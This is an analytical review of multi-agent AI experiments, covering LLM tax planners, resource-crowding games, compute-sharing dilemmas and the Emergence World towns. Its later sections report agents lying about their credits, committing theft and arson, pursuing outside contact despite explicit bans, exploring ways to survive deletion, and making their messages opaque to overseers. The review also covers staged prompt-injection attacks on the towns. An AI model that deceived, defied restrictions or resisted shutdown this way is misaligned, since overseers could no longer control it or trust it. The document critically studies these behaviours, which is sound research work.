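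The researchers then wrote a simple formula to imitate the learned rule. It shares a fraction $w$ of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool. At 150 units, $w$ is only 0.2 per cent. At 190 it is 32 per cent, and at 200 everyone gets the same. People earned about as much under this formula as under the first learned planner, and more equally. A retrained planner later earned them somewhat more, but they still preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison favoured it, though, because the researchers explained to players how the formula worked but told them only what the learned planner was trying to achieve.

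Imitators learn from how people behaved under old rules, but people may behave differently under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues address this by testing each new rule on people, retraining the imitators on the results and repeating. They started from a random rule and, after about seven rounds, had one that players preferred to strong alternatives designed by people. Players who know that their choices will shape the next rule could still try to manipulate it, much as the simulated workers manipulated their tax bills.

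### Language models as workers and planners

Researchers have since replaced both the workers and the planner with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with skills drawn from US census data. Each worker read a description of its situation and chose its hours. The planner read a record of earlier tax rates and their results and proposed changes, rather than retraining a network.

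The two levels still had to learn at different speeds. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, welfare reached 62 per cent of the best known value. With 128 steps between changes it reached 90 per cent, and waiting longer brought no further gain. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax.

In the main test, the planner's schedule produced 93 per cent more welfare than the US rates. A schedule that the researchers tuned by trial and error, starting from the planner's, produced 114 per cent more. The size of both gains depends on the attitudes to tax that the model, unusually, built into its workers. The workers had personalities, and one of them, an entrepreneur, was told that higher taxes feel like a punishment. A worker that judged itself dissatisfied with its taxes lost much of its utility. The workers' response to tax was therefore partly scripted, whereas the Salesforce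 workers had to learn theirs. In a version with elections, two of the three workers kept voting each other in as planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner raised equality without a substantial loss of productivity. Other researchers still train the government by reinforcement learning. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses an economy in which the government learns to set a basic income together with taxes on income, wealth and spending.

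*Economic World Model* (2026) gave a language model a simulated economy to consult before it chose tax policy. Simulated GDP was about 6 per cent higher than when the language model chose without consulting the simulation, both in normal conditions and during an epidemic. The goal in these tests was to raise GDP, with no term for equality, and the language model generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes.

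## Agents sharing a limited supply of computing power: when cleverer agents crowd each other out

The planner in the simulated economy could steer the workers because it set the rates and handed out the revenue. Agents that share a server, a wireless channel or a row of charging points may have no such planner. Each has to decide whether to claim some of the supply before it knows what the others will do. The system overloads if too many claim at once, and part of the supply goes to waste if too few do. Scarcity made the agents in Gathering fire on each other, but these agents can interfere with each other only by claiming some of the supply.

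The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using a bar called El Farol, which is worth visiting only if it isn't too full. If everyone expects the bar to be empty, they all go, and the forecast is wrong. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two options and those on the less crowded side win. The drivers who made traffic chaotic by all switching roads at once faced a similar problem.

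Randomness is a partial remedy. If $N$ agents share a resource of capacity $C$, each can claim with probability $C/N$, so that demand equals capacity on average. For four agents and a capacity of two, this means flipping a coin. Three or four of them then claim in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so the resource overloads 31 per cent of the time. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use this rule as a benchmark and show why agents that reason alike can do worse. If each claims with probability $p$ and any two agents' choices have correlation $\rho$, the variance of total demand is

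$$\text{Var} = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

For the four coin-flippers, the variance in demand is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always choose alike. When they choose alike, demand is either zero or four, and the resource overloads half the time.

### Seven small language models

Johnson's study of March 2026 separates four influences that are mixed together in animal and human groups: how varied the agents are, whether each one learns, whether they form groups, and how scarce the resource is. Seven agents competed for a resource with a capacity of one to six. The study ran each setting that needed simulation 20 times, with 500 rounds per run.

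The agents were old and very small language models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each received a string of digits showing how many agents had made a claim in each of the last ten rounds, and predicted the next digit. Software outside the agent then added up the probabilities the agent had given to every digit from 0 to the capacity, $C$. The sum, $q$, is the agent's forecast of the probability that there will be room. The agents did not discuss anything, and they never saw the rules or the capacity.

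Each agent also had a disposition $d$ between 0 and 1, which set how far it followed its own forecast. It claimed with probability

$$d\,q + (1-d)(1-q)$$

If the forecast chance of room is 30 per cent, an agent with $d=1$ claims 30 per cent of the time, an agent with $d=0$ does the opposite and claims 70 per cent of the time, and an agent with $d=0.5$ ignores the forecast and flips a coin. Agents that claimed earned 1 point when there was room and lost 1 when the resource overloaded. Agents that did not claim got the reverse.

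Johnson compared five kinds of population:

| Level | Agents | Individual learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical, each claiming with probability $C/N$ | no | no |
| 2 | identical models | yes | no |
| 3 | different models | no | no |
| 4 | different models | yes | no |
| 5 | different models | yes | yes |

Learning changed only an agent's disposition, in small random steps, not the language model. At level 5, extra software let agents sense one another's dispositions and join the group most like themselves. An agent built up loyalty to its group when they did well together, and left when its loyalty fell too low.

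At capacities below four, level 1 overloaded least and level 2 most. Level 5 overloaded less than level 4, by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of two. At capacities of four or more, levels 4 and 5 were the best and almost never overloaded, but groups now increased overload slightly. The curves also crossed near half the population size when Johnson used 11 or 15 agents. With 15 agents, groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 40 per cent of the population and raised it by 8.9 points at 67 per cent.

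Johnson explains the effect of groups by their size. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If a group of $n$ agents acts together, its contribution to the variance of demand grows with $n^2$. A single group of seven contributes 49, while the split into three, three and one contributes 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The smaller groups cause smaller surges in demand, which helps when the resource is scarce. When it is plentiful, they keep demand more variable than it would be if each agent acted separately.

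Designers can know the ratio of capacity to population, $C/N$, before they deploy any agents. Johnson advises using simple, identical agents when this ratio is below about one half and varied agents that learn when it is higher. Seven electric cars sharing two charging points have a ratio of 0.29, so they should run simple, identical software. With five charging points the ratio is 0.71, and varied software that learns should do better.

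### How far the ratio reaches

The simplest population has an advantage that its description hides. Its agents claim with probability $C/N$, so somebody has already told them both numbers, and the more elaborate agents have to manage without. Cheap software that lacked this setting could do very badly. A fair coin, which ignores the capacity, makes a useful comparison. These are the overload rates for seven agents that choose independently:

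| Capacity | Coin weighted to $C/N$ | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four, where Johnson's curves also cross, although neither population has any intelligence. At a capacity of one, level 5 agents overloaded the supply 91.5 per cent of the time, close to the fair coin's 94 per cent. Johnson also reports that when capacity was above four, the average number of level 5 agents claiming stayed at around three or four instead of rising to fill it. The crossover may therefore reflect little more than these agents claiming about half the time. A population that claimed more often would need a higher ratio of capacity to agents before its overloads disappeared.

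Overload also doesn't measure waste. If three or four agents claim at a capacity of six, a third to a half of the resource goes unused. The weighted coin overloads more often at that capacity because it aims for full use. A designer who knows the number of agents and the capacity could do better than either approach by giving the agents a rota. Seven agents taking turns at two charging points would never overload them or leave one empty, as long as they could agree on the order.

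Johnson's claim that some individuals profit greatly from scarcity needs a similar correction. At a capacity of one, level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds. But the resource had room in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so they must have won at least three quarters of all rounds by correctly staying away. The reward function counts staying away as a win in those rounds, but a medical monitor that needed the channel would not have been able to use it.

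Mori and Johnson show that the reward function itself can pull agents away from safe behaviour. With three agents and a capacity of one, the average number of winners is highest when each agent claims half the time, but the resource then overloads in 50 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent for the weighted coin. In the seven-agent game at a capacity of one, however, claiming and holding back earn the same average reward when every agent claims about 18 per cent of the time, and this equilibrium would overload the resource in 37 per cent of rounds. The agents overloaded it far more often, so most of the failure came from how they forecast and learned.

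Other learners do much better. The review of game dynamics by Zheng and colleagues describes Q-learners that played the El Farol game and could see how many agents had gone to the bar in the last round. When their choices were moderately random, they reached the best possible coordination. Most settled into fixed habits, while one kept switching, which benefited all the others but not itself. With earlier Q-learners, which could see only their own past actions, the bar never stopped swinging between crowded and empty.

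Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, studied a minority game with 301 agents and room for 150 on each side. The ratio of room on each side to agents was almost exactly one half, where Johnson's rule predicts that sophistication makes little difference. Yet Q-learners that could see which side had won the last three rounds used the two resources more evenly than random choice would. Adding agents that picked between two fixed strategies made use of the resources more even still, until the share of these agents passed a threshold and the balance suddenly worsened. The ratio is therefore a reasonable warning for agents like Johnson's, but we also need to know what the agents observe and what their learning can change.

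### Are larger models worse?

For a comparison of larger and smaller models, which his own five levels do not test, Johnson cites the companion study by Mori and Johnson. That study gave commercial language models the rules in plain words, including the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, while smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the expected rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

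Across the study's 43 runs, the personalities in the prompts and the way the researchers added randomness changed along with model size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these other two changes may account for part of the gap. All of the models tested are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Personality alone had a very large effect. In groups of three large models with a capacity of one, the researchers gave every agent the same short description:

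| Description | Rounds overloaded |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Likes to do the opposite of others | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Expects things to work out | 89% |

A sentence or two in the prompt thus moved overload by 64 percentage points, compared with 19 for model size.

Mori and Johnson suspect that large models overload the resource because they reason alike and so act together, but this cannot be the whole explanation. An overload in the four-agent game requires at least three claims, so if it happens in 72.5 per cent of rounds, average demand must be at least 2.175, which is above the capacity of two. The large models were claiming too often and perhaps also at the same moments. The results from groups with shared personalities also suggest that acting together is not the whole explanation, since their members' choices were almost uncorrelated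 from round to round, even among the optimists. The evidence that cleverer agents crowd each other out is therefore weak, and an instruction to be careful might have removed most of the problem.

### Five agents and 20 units of compute

A claim in these games is all or nothing, but agents on a real server can ask for more or less. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five agents a server with 20 units of computing power per round (teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second). The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and the quality of their work rose with the power they received. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to 20 or less, everyone got what they had asked for. Otherwise the server cut every request:

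$$\text{power received} = \text{request} \times \left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2$$

Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, so an equal share is 4 units. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40, twice the supply, and each receives only 2, so half of the server's power is lost.

The formula creates a social dilemma, as the four payoffs introduced with shove-or-yield show. Here cooperation means asking for 4 and defection means asking for 8. If all the agents cooperate, each gets $R = 4$, and if all defect, each gets $P = 2$. A lone defector gets $T = 5.6$, and a lone cooperator among defectors gets $S = 1.2$. These are the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round, an agent gets the most computing power by asking for 8, whatever the other four request.

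An agent that cared only about its own work would therefore ask for the maximum, but the researchers also told the agents to avoid triggering the cuts. They tried three versions of the prompt. One ranked the quality of the agent's own work above avoiding cuts, another reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Each run lasted five rounds, with a report after every round on what each agent received and how severe the cut was.

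The agents asked for too much under all three prompts. Losses were smaller when the prompt put the system first or left the goals unranked than when it put the agent's own quality first, but neither prompt brought total requests down to 20. Some agents never lowered their requests, apparently counting on the others to do it. Huang and colleagues conclude that information and instructions are not enough, and that such a server may need firm limits or a better way for agents to coordinate. Five rounds and three repetitions of each condition are too few to show whether the agents would eventually have found a solution.

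A designer could have predicted the excess requests from the formula and could remove most of the harm by changing it, because the loss comes from the square. If the server cut requests in proportion, five agents asking for 8 units would each receive 4, and no power would be wasted. An agent could still gain by asking for more than its neighbours, but a limit of 4 units each whenever the server was full would remove that advantage. Real overloads can destroy capacity, so a proportional cut may not always be possible, but in this experiment the designers chose how much power excess requests would waste.

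### Promises on a shared machine

Agents sometimes create their own arrangements for sharing. About 1,200 agents at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation, but they used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) cite this incident in *SCARCE* as a reason to study such arrangements under controlled conditions.

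In the experiment, five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program from its documentation and a working copy that they could run but not read. They had to run everything on one shared machine, which only one agent could use at a time. Each agent typically had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, with up to four tasks in a row. To get time on the machine, an agent declared a bid, the length of time it wanted and its preferred place in the queue. It could then send private messages before all the agents voted on the order.

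Agents had instructions to decide mainly by price, but recent large models added rules of their own. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because everyone could apply that rule without further discussion. Another later cited it as the established rule. Some agents kept a promise when breaking it would have brought them a better place, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Agents also agreed to alternate, repaid favours and gave way to rivals close to their deadlines.

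Kumar and colleagues used language models to label the behaviour in each round. In the first task, Claude Opus 5 reciprocated in 19 per cent of rounds and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 18 per cent. GLM-5.3 also formed coalitions in 27 per cent. Smaller or older models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, almost never did either and relied on standard rules such as letting the shortest job go first. Giving Luna more time to reason did not change that.

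Agents sometimes cooperated in ways that put others at a disadvantage. Coalition members favoured an ally over an outsider with a similar claim in up to 6 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in another experiment, where three agents shared cheap processor time. One used a free action to move a second ahead of the third in the queue. The second later returned the favour, reasoning that the third would then run out of money.

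Partnerships also became rarer as runs went on, and bids rose. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3, another Chinese model. An early advantage did not always last. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 500 extra credits, it won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while its budget was nearly full, but in only 11 per cent once it had spent most of it.

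Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the informal rules helped the agents as a group. No agent finished rebuilding its program in the first task, and they have not yet compared the negotiated order with one set by a central scheduler.

### Talking, remembering and meeting again

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Crowding game | Compute requests | Shared coding machine |
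|---|---|---|---|
| What agents learn about each other | total number of claims | what each received and how large the cut was | bids, reasons and private messages |
| Length | 500 rounds | 5 rounds | many rounds over up to four tasks |
| Excess demand | every claim fails | every share shrinks | agents wait in a queue |

Repetition alone is not enough, since Johnson's agents played 500 rounds without solving the problem at low capacities. They saw only a total, so they could not tell which agent had held back and so could not repay it later.

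The evidence is strongest for memory. When Kumar and colleagues removed GLM-5.3's memory of earlier rounds, reciprocity, coalitions, loyalty and concern for reputation all fell to zero. But memory did not produce these behaviours in the smaller models, so it seems necessary but not sufficient.

The evidence that communication led to relationships is weaker. Models that formed more relationships also sent more private messages, with GLM-5.3 sending over seven times as many as the older Kimi K2.6, but the relationships may just as easily have led to the messages. Running the experiment without private messages would help settle this.

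The queue may matter more than any of these differences. Five agents cannot overload a machine that admits one at a time, however badly they negotiate. Their promises affected who used the machine first and for how long, whereas the agents on the 20-unit server could destroy half of the supply. These studies therefore don't show that talking is what prevents overload.

A direct test would let the five agents on that server exchange messages and remember past rounds, while keeping the same formula for cuts. If they agreed to ask for 4 units each, an agent that broke the agreement would gain about 1.6 units once, then lose 2 units in every later round if the others responded by asking for 8 each time. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the agent's discount factor is above roughly 0.44, so even fairly impatient agents would have a reason to keep it. They would lose that reason in a round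 they knew was the last, and if they knew the length of the run from the start, expecting the agreement to fail in the last round could lead them to break it earlier.

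## Emergence World: towns of language models that must earn energy to survive

Emergence World was a group of simulated towns that the New York company Emergence AI ran in the spring of 2026. Its residents, like the agents that bargained over a shared coding machine, were language models that had finished their training before the experiment began. They received no points, and their neural networks were not adjusted while the town ran. Before each turn, the software gave the model a description of its situation, including how much energy it had left and a warning that it would die if it ran out. How the model reacted to that warning depended on its earlier training.

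A resident can still change over time, because the description also contains its memories and its relationships with other residents. If it steals in the second week but not in the first, the same network is responding to different text. The designers have no reward function to adjust, but they can choose the model, the wording and the available actions.

### Energy, credits and votes

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares five towns that each ran for 15 days. Every town had the same ten characters, more than 40 places and over 120 tools, which are actions such as walking somewhere, sending a message or voting. The towns differed only in which language models ran the characters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten characters in one town. In the fifth town, Grok and Gemini ran three characters each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini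 ran two each.

A resident's energy falls constantly, and to restore it the resident has to go home and spend credits. Each resident starts with three. Every few days, the residents present their recent achievements and vote on who should get more credits, so they compete for each other's votes. They can also give credits away or steal them. A theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten, so on the first day a thief could double its three credits with one theft. The victim and any bystanders know who did it.

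Residents also have to keep up their knowledge, self-care and influence. They can gain influence by getting a proposal passed, writing a good blog post or asserting physical dominance, for instance by punching someone. The prompt lists punching as an option and then describes violence as criminal.

Residents had tools for punching, theft and arson, each described as illegal or criminal. The arson tool's description included an instruction to use it only if the resident's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues say they provided these tools to create moral dilemmas.

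A proposal passes when 70 per cent of all residents support it. The proposer counts as one supporter, so in a full town a proposal needs six more votes. A successful proposal can change the constitution, redistribute credits, or create or remove a resident.

### What happened in the five towns

The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*. They count successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

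| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes on proposals | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | the most of any town, with approval near 55% | 15 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | none | 0 |

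Towns with more crime did not always have more deaths. No one died in the Gemini town, which had the most crime. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all its residents died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. In the apple-gathering game, hitting another agent gave the attacker time alone with the food, but punching someone in Emergence World earns no credits. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that Grok's residents spent their time hurting each other instead of earning energy.

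Claude's residents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. Emergence AI describes their 98 per cent approval rate as rubber-stamping. The voting rule probably exaggerates their agreement, because a proposal passes automatically at the sixth vote in favour and slower residents may never have had a chance to object. The town averaged just under six votes per proposal. Even so, only about seven votes in the whole run went against a proposal, although the prompt told residents not to vote for everything.

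The Claude town also had the most confirmed lying. Residents told neighbours that they had no credits and would shut down without one, when the town's ledger showed that they had credits to spend. The researchers used another language model to flag possible deception and checked its flags against the ledger. They confirmed 18 such pleas in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These numbers overstate how often residents decided to lie, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. Still, residents of the Claude town lied to get energy even though they had no recorded crimes.

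### How models behaved in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues argue that a model tested alone may behave differently in a group, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They compared how often each model's actions broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
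| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The company highlighted Claude, which it said had adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The figure for Claude comes from three acts by one resident, Kade, out of 8,168 actions by two residents. On day 10, after a resident called Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice.

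Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers in this way. Retaliation is at least as good an explanation, since Kade's counterpart in the Claude town never faced an arsonist. The evidence that Kade changed is also weak. The counterpart broke no rules in 1,826 actions, but an agent that broke rules at Kade's average rate in the mixed town would have about a one in four chance of breaking none in that many actions.

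Grok's tenfold drop is much larger, but the roles could account for part of it. Flora and Anchor were among the characters who fought on the first day in the Grok town, and Gemini played both of them in the mixed town. Roles or personal histories clearly mattered in the mixed town, because its three Gemini residents behaved very differently. Flora broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions, Mira in 3.1 per cent and Anchor in 0.6 per cent. To separate the effect of company from that of role, the researchers would have to compare the same model playing the same character in both kinds of town, over several runs.

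Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten had died by then, according to Emergence AI's post. Everyone in the Gemini town survived, although its crime rate was higher.

The survivors tried to replace some of the dead. They passed a proposal to create a resident called Lux, and two of them published a letter welcoming it. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared.

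### Mira and Flora

Mira and Flora became the best-known residents of Emergence World. SAN called them the AI Bonnie and Clyde. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc* told a love story in which the pair despaired of their town's government and set fire to the town. In this account, Mira then left Flora out of guilt and killed itself. Mira supposedly wrote in its last message that they would meet again in the permanent archive.

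The action logs confirm the crimes. Mira and Flora committed 216 of the 237 offences (91 per cent) in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town. Flora burned three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12. But the exact numbers are unreliable, because the paper gives Flora's arson attacks as 28 in one place and 56 in another, and the company's total for the town is 352 crimes, not 237.

Emergence AI also reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". That sentence does not mention guilt. The word "suicide" also leaves out the other residents, who must have supported the removal too, because removing a resident takes the support of 70 per cent of the town.

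According to SAN, the two had labelled each other romantic partners. This was one of 20 relationship labels residents could choose from, and the prompt urged every resident to hug, kiss and flirt. The label is therefore weak evidence that the two felt anything.

Some reports also put the couple in the wrong town. *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* places them in the Gemini town. That town had its own Mira and Flora, but all ten of its residents survived, so Mira's removal must have happened in another town.

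Viewers of *Agence* had to imagine what its creatures felt, but language models write diaries that reporters can quote as accounts of an inner life. Verdict quotes the company's description of the episode as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". The vote was recorded, but whether Mira chose to die in any richer sense depends on how much weight one gives to a language model's account of itself. In *The World that deleted itself*, reamby objects that most coverage treated the deletion as spectacle and moved on.

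### Can the first week predict the rest?

Akkil and colleagues say that the towns had clearly diverged within a week and that their final character was essentially fixed by then. They conclude that it looks possible to predict early how a town will turn out. Such predictions could let a designer stop a town before it collapses.

Everyone in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns was dead by the end of the first week, so for these two of the five towns, that week already includes the outcome. In the other three, early behaviour was a rough guide to later behaviour at best. The researchers published daily totals of the actions that their language-model classifier flagged as violations, a looser measure than the crime count because it includes attempts and mere mentions. By day 7, it had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini town and 127 in the mixed town. At the same rate, the totals after 17 days of logs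 would have been about 605 and 308, but they were 1,018 and 600. The projection ranks the towns correctly but falls well short of both totals.

The Claude town's later behaviour was harder to predict from its early behaviour. The classifier flagged nothing there for the first nine days, so an observer who stopped watching after a week would have expected the town to stay honest. All 29 of the town's flags came later, including the 18 false pleas for credits.

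The claim also needs results from more runs. The researchers say they ran each configuration several times and that the general outcome was consistent, but they report only one representative run for each and don't say how many runs they did or how much the results varied. Zheng and Trott's team measured how closely tax schedules agreed across repeated runs of their simulated economy, and a similar measure would help here.

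Observing a town's first week is useful for forecasting when towns with the same model can end differently. If the repeated runs really did end the same way, the model's name would be enough to predict the outcome, and the first week would add little. To show that early observation works, researchers would have to write down a forecasting rule using some runs and then test it on others. Akkil and colleagues labelled the outcomes themselves, after the towns had finished.

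Emergence AI's post is less optimistic than the paper. It describes tipping points at which coordination suddenly collapses, and warns that monitoring a system and stepping in may be too slow. Five runs are too few to show which description is right.

### How much of the behaviour was in the instructions?

The prompts partly encouraged conflict. Anchor's role was called conflict mediator, but its instructions were to manufacture conflict, treat complacency as the enemy and use physical confrontation. Flora's were to track credits, propose taxes and penalties, and destabilise rivals if useful. On the first day in the Grok town, Anchor hit a neighbour while shouting about punching out complacency. Flora threatened Anchor with talk of stagnation and tax evaders, then robbed it five minutes later. Nobody had ordered the residents to do these things at those moments, but they were acting out their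 roles in nearly the same words as their prompts.

The prompts cannot explain the differences between towns, though, since every model received the same ones. Claude's Flora responded to the same role by proposing an inaction tax, and its Anchor proposed that all public research claims must be testable. The roles and tools made crime likely enough to observe, and the model determined whether a resident acted on its role by proposing laws or by punching other residents. Some models may also have treated the scenario as fiction because of the talk of characters and revenge. Running the towns again with neutral role descriptions would show how much of the crime depended on the wording.

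These results are not a reliable basis for ranking companies. Akkil and colleagues used cheap versions of the models because a 15-day run is expensive, and they warn that each company's best model might behave differently. They also ran Grok in a version that does not reason before it acts, which may have made its residents more impulsive. In a town of ten, one or two residents can dominate the results, as Mira and Flora did.

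Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Verdict notes that it builds autonomous agents and systems for managing them, and the company describes its business in *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*. It ends its post on the towns by arguing that training alone cannot reliably restrain such agents and that they need formally verified safety systems, in which software proves that an action meets certain conditions before allowing it. The study did not test such a system, and the Claude town went 15 days without a crime under written prohibitions alone. The company did release the prompts, settings and logs, so others can check the analysis. In *Emergence World*, aigovernancelead counts this openness among the study's strengths, and lists the engineered incentives and small scale as weaknesses.

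The argument for blocking actions is reasonable, even if it comes from the seller. A resident cannot burn down a library if the software blocks the action, just as hiders could no longer run away forever once OpenAI enclosed the arena. But residents sent their false pleas for credits as ordinary messages, and a designer cannot block ordinary messages without also stopping the residents from talking.

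### Emergence World 2

In September 2026, Emergence AI published a second experiment with newer and mostly larger models. Inc. Russia describes eight towns of ten residents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model. Four were American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), two were Chinese (Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek v4 Pro) and one was European (Mistral Medium 3.5). The eighth town mixed several models. Barkley (2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*) counts only seven towns, probably because he left out the mixed one. Most towns ran for 16 days, and the mixed one ran for 21.

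The Grok town again ended on the fourth day, after all its residents had run out of energy. Because this town used a newer version of Grok, the repeated outcome is the best evidence so far that a model's behaviour in these towns can be predicted. It does not show that Grok agents would fail in a different kind of world, since the two experiments may share features that make survival especially hard for Grok.

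Mixing models again seemed to reduce harmful behaviour in some residents. According to Inc. Russia, some residents that committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful acts a day when living with others of the same model almost stopped when they lived with different models. Grok's residents still used violence or committed crimes more often than the others.

This time the researchers also staged attacks on the towns. From day 4 to day 7, they sent residents messages that linked to a malicious page or contained harmful instructions. Residents in all seven surviving towns recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but some continued to handle the material, and a few saved it in their memory as useful technical information. One tried to open a malicious link about 46 hours after the attack ended.

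On day 10, every resident saw a forged memo saying that lawmakers planned to shut down advanced AI systems, including the residents' own world. No town checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, Gemini's residents passed an act to preserve their legacy, and they later abolished their central bank. A few DeepSeek residents investigated and published a correction after two and three-quarter hours, but the false claim kept spreading. Claude's residents took two days to publish a correction. Barkley adds that some agents explored ways to survive deletion.

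Residents of the Claude town also started a project that nobody had assigned. While studying their economy, they concluded that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. The researchers imposed four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the residents' instructions, but the residents kept pursuing the goal. The researchers finally stopped the outreach by closing off the means of contact. The residents then took a collective vow of silence and sent about 81 per cent fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working.

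The residents' language changed too. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, reports that people could not decipher up to half of the messages in some towns. The Bulgarian article *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that GPT-5.5's residents shortened their messages and dropped the grammar, while Gemini's became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's co-founder, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Unreadable messages are a problem for anyone supervising the agents, but they are not enough to establish a motive, because people who work together for long enough also develop shorthand that outsiders cannot follow.

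The researchers ran each of these towns only once and warn that the results show what can happen, not how often it does.

### The Energy Society

A smaller study from July 2026 changes one feature at a time and repeats every version five times. In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli gave five small language models a stock of energy that fell whenever they produced text. The cost of a response was

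$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), including those it uses for reasoning, and $S$ is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A response of 5,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 150 units and a model of size 9 225. Thinking for longer might help an agent earn more, but it also brings the agent closer to running out.

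In each of 30 rounds, the agents recommended actions to one another, and then each chose to answer an exam question, donate energy or do nothing. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on the question's difficulty, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy could not take part until another agent donated some.

The researchers compared agents told to maximise their own energy with agents told to maximise the total energy of the group. The two prompts differed by a single sentence.

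With the selfish goal, none of the models donated. The three smaller models survived all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones were active for only 14 and 5 rounds on average before running out of energy. With the shared goal, the larger models were active for 19 and 10 rounds because the others kept reviving them. One small model, Gemma4-E4B, spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

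One sentence was enough to make the agents help each other, but they did not work out whom it was worth helping, and their donations probably worked against the shared goal. A donation only moves energy from one agent to another, so it raises the group's total only if the recipient then earns more than it spends. The largest model earned back about 36 units for every 100 it spent, so reviving it with 100 units would leave the group about 64 units worse off once it had spent them.

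The rules of the world had an even larger effect than the goal. When all models lost the same amount of energy per token, every agent survived under both goals and nobody donated. Cutting the number of questions from twelve to six did not cause a general collapse, and the three smaller models still survived every round with the selfish goal. Without the discussion phase, selfish agents chose the same question as another agent 21 times per run instead of 13, but they survived longer because they produced less text and so used less energy. When the researchers removed the agents' memories, the share of hard questions that selfish agents attempted rose from 38 to 57 per cent, presumably because they could not remember failing.

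In a final version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one model did this, four times across all the runs with the selfish goal. Agents sometimes used the discussion for their own benefit. Those with the selfish goal more often recommended the same question to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward.

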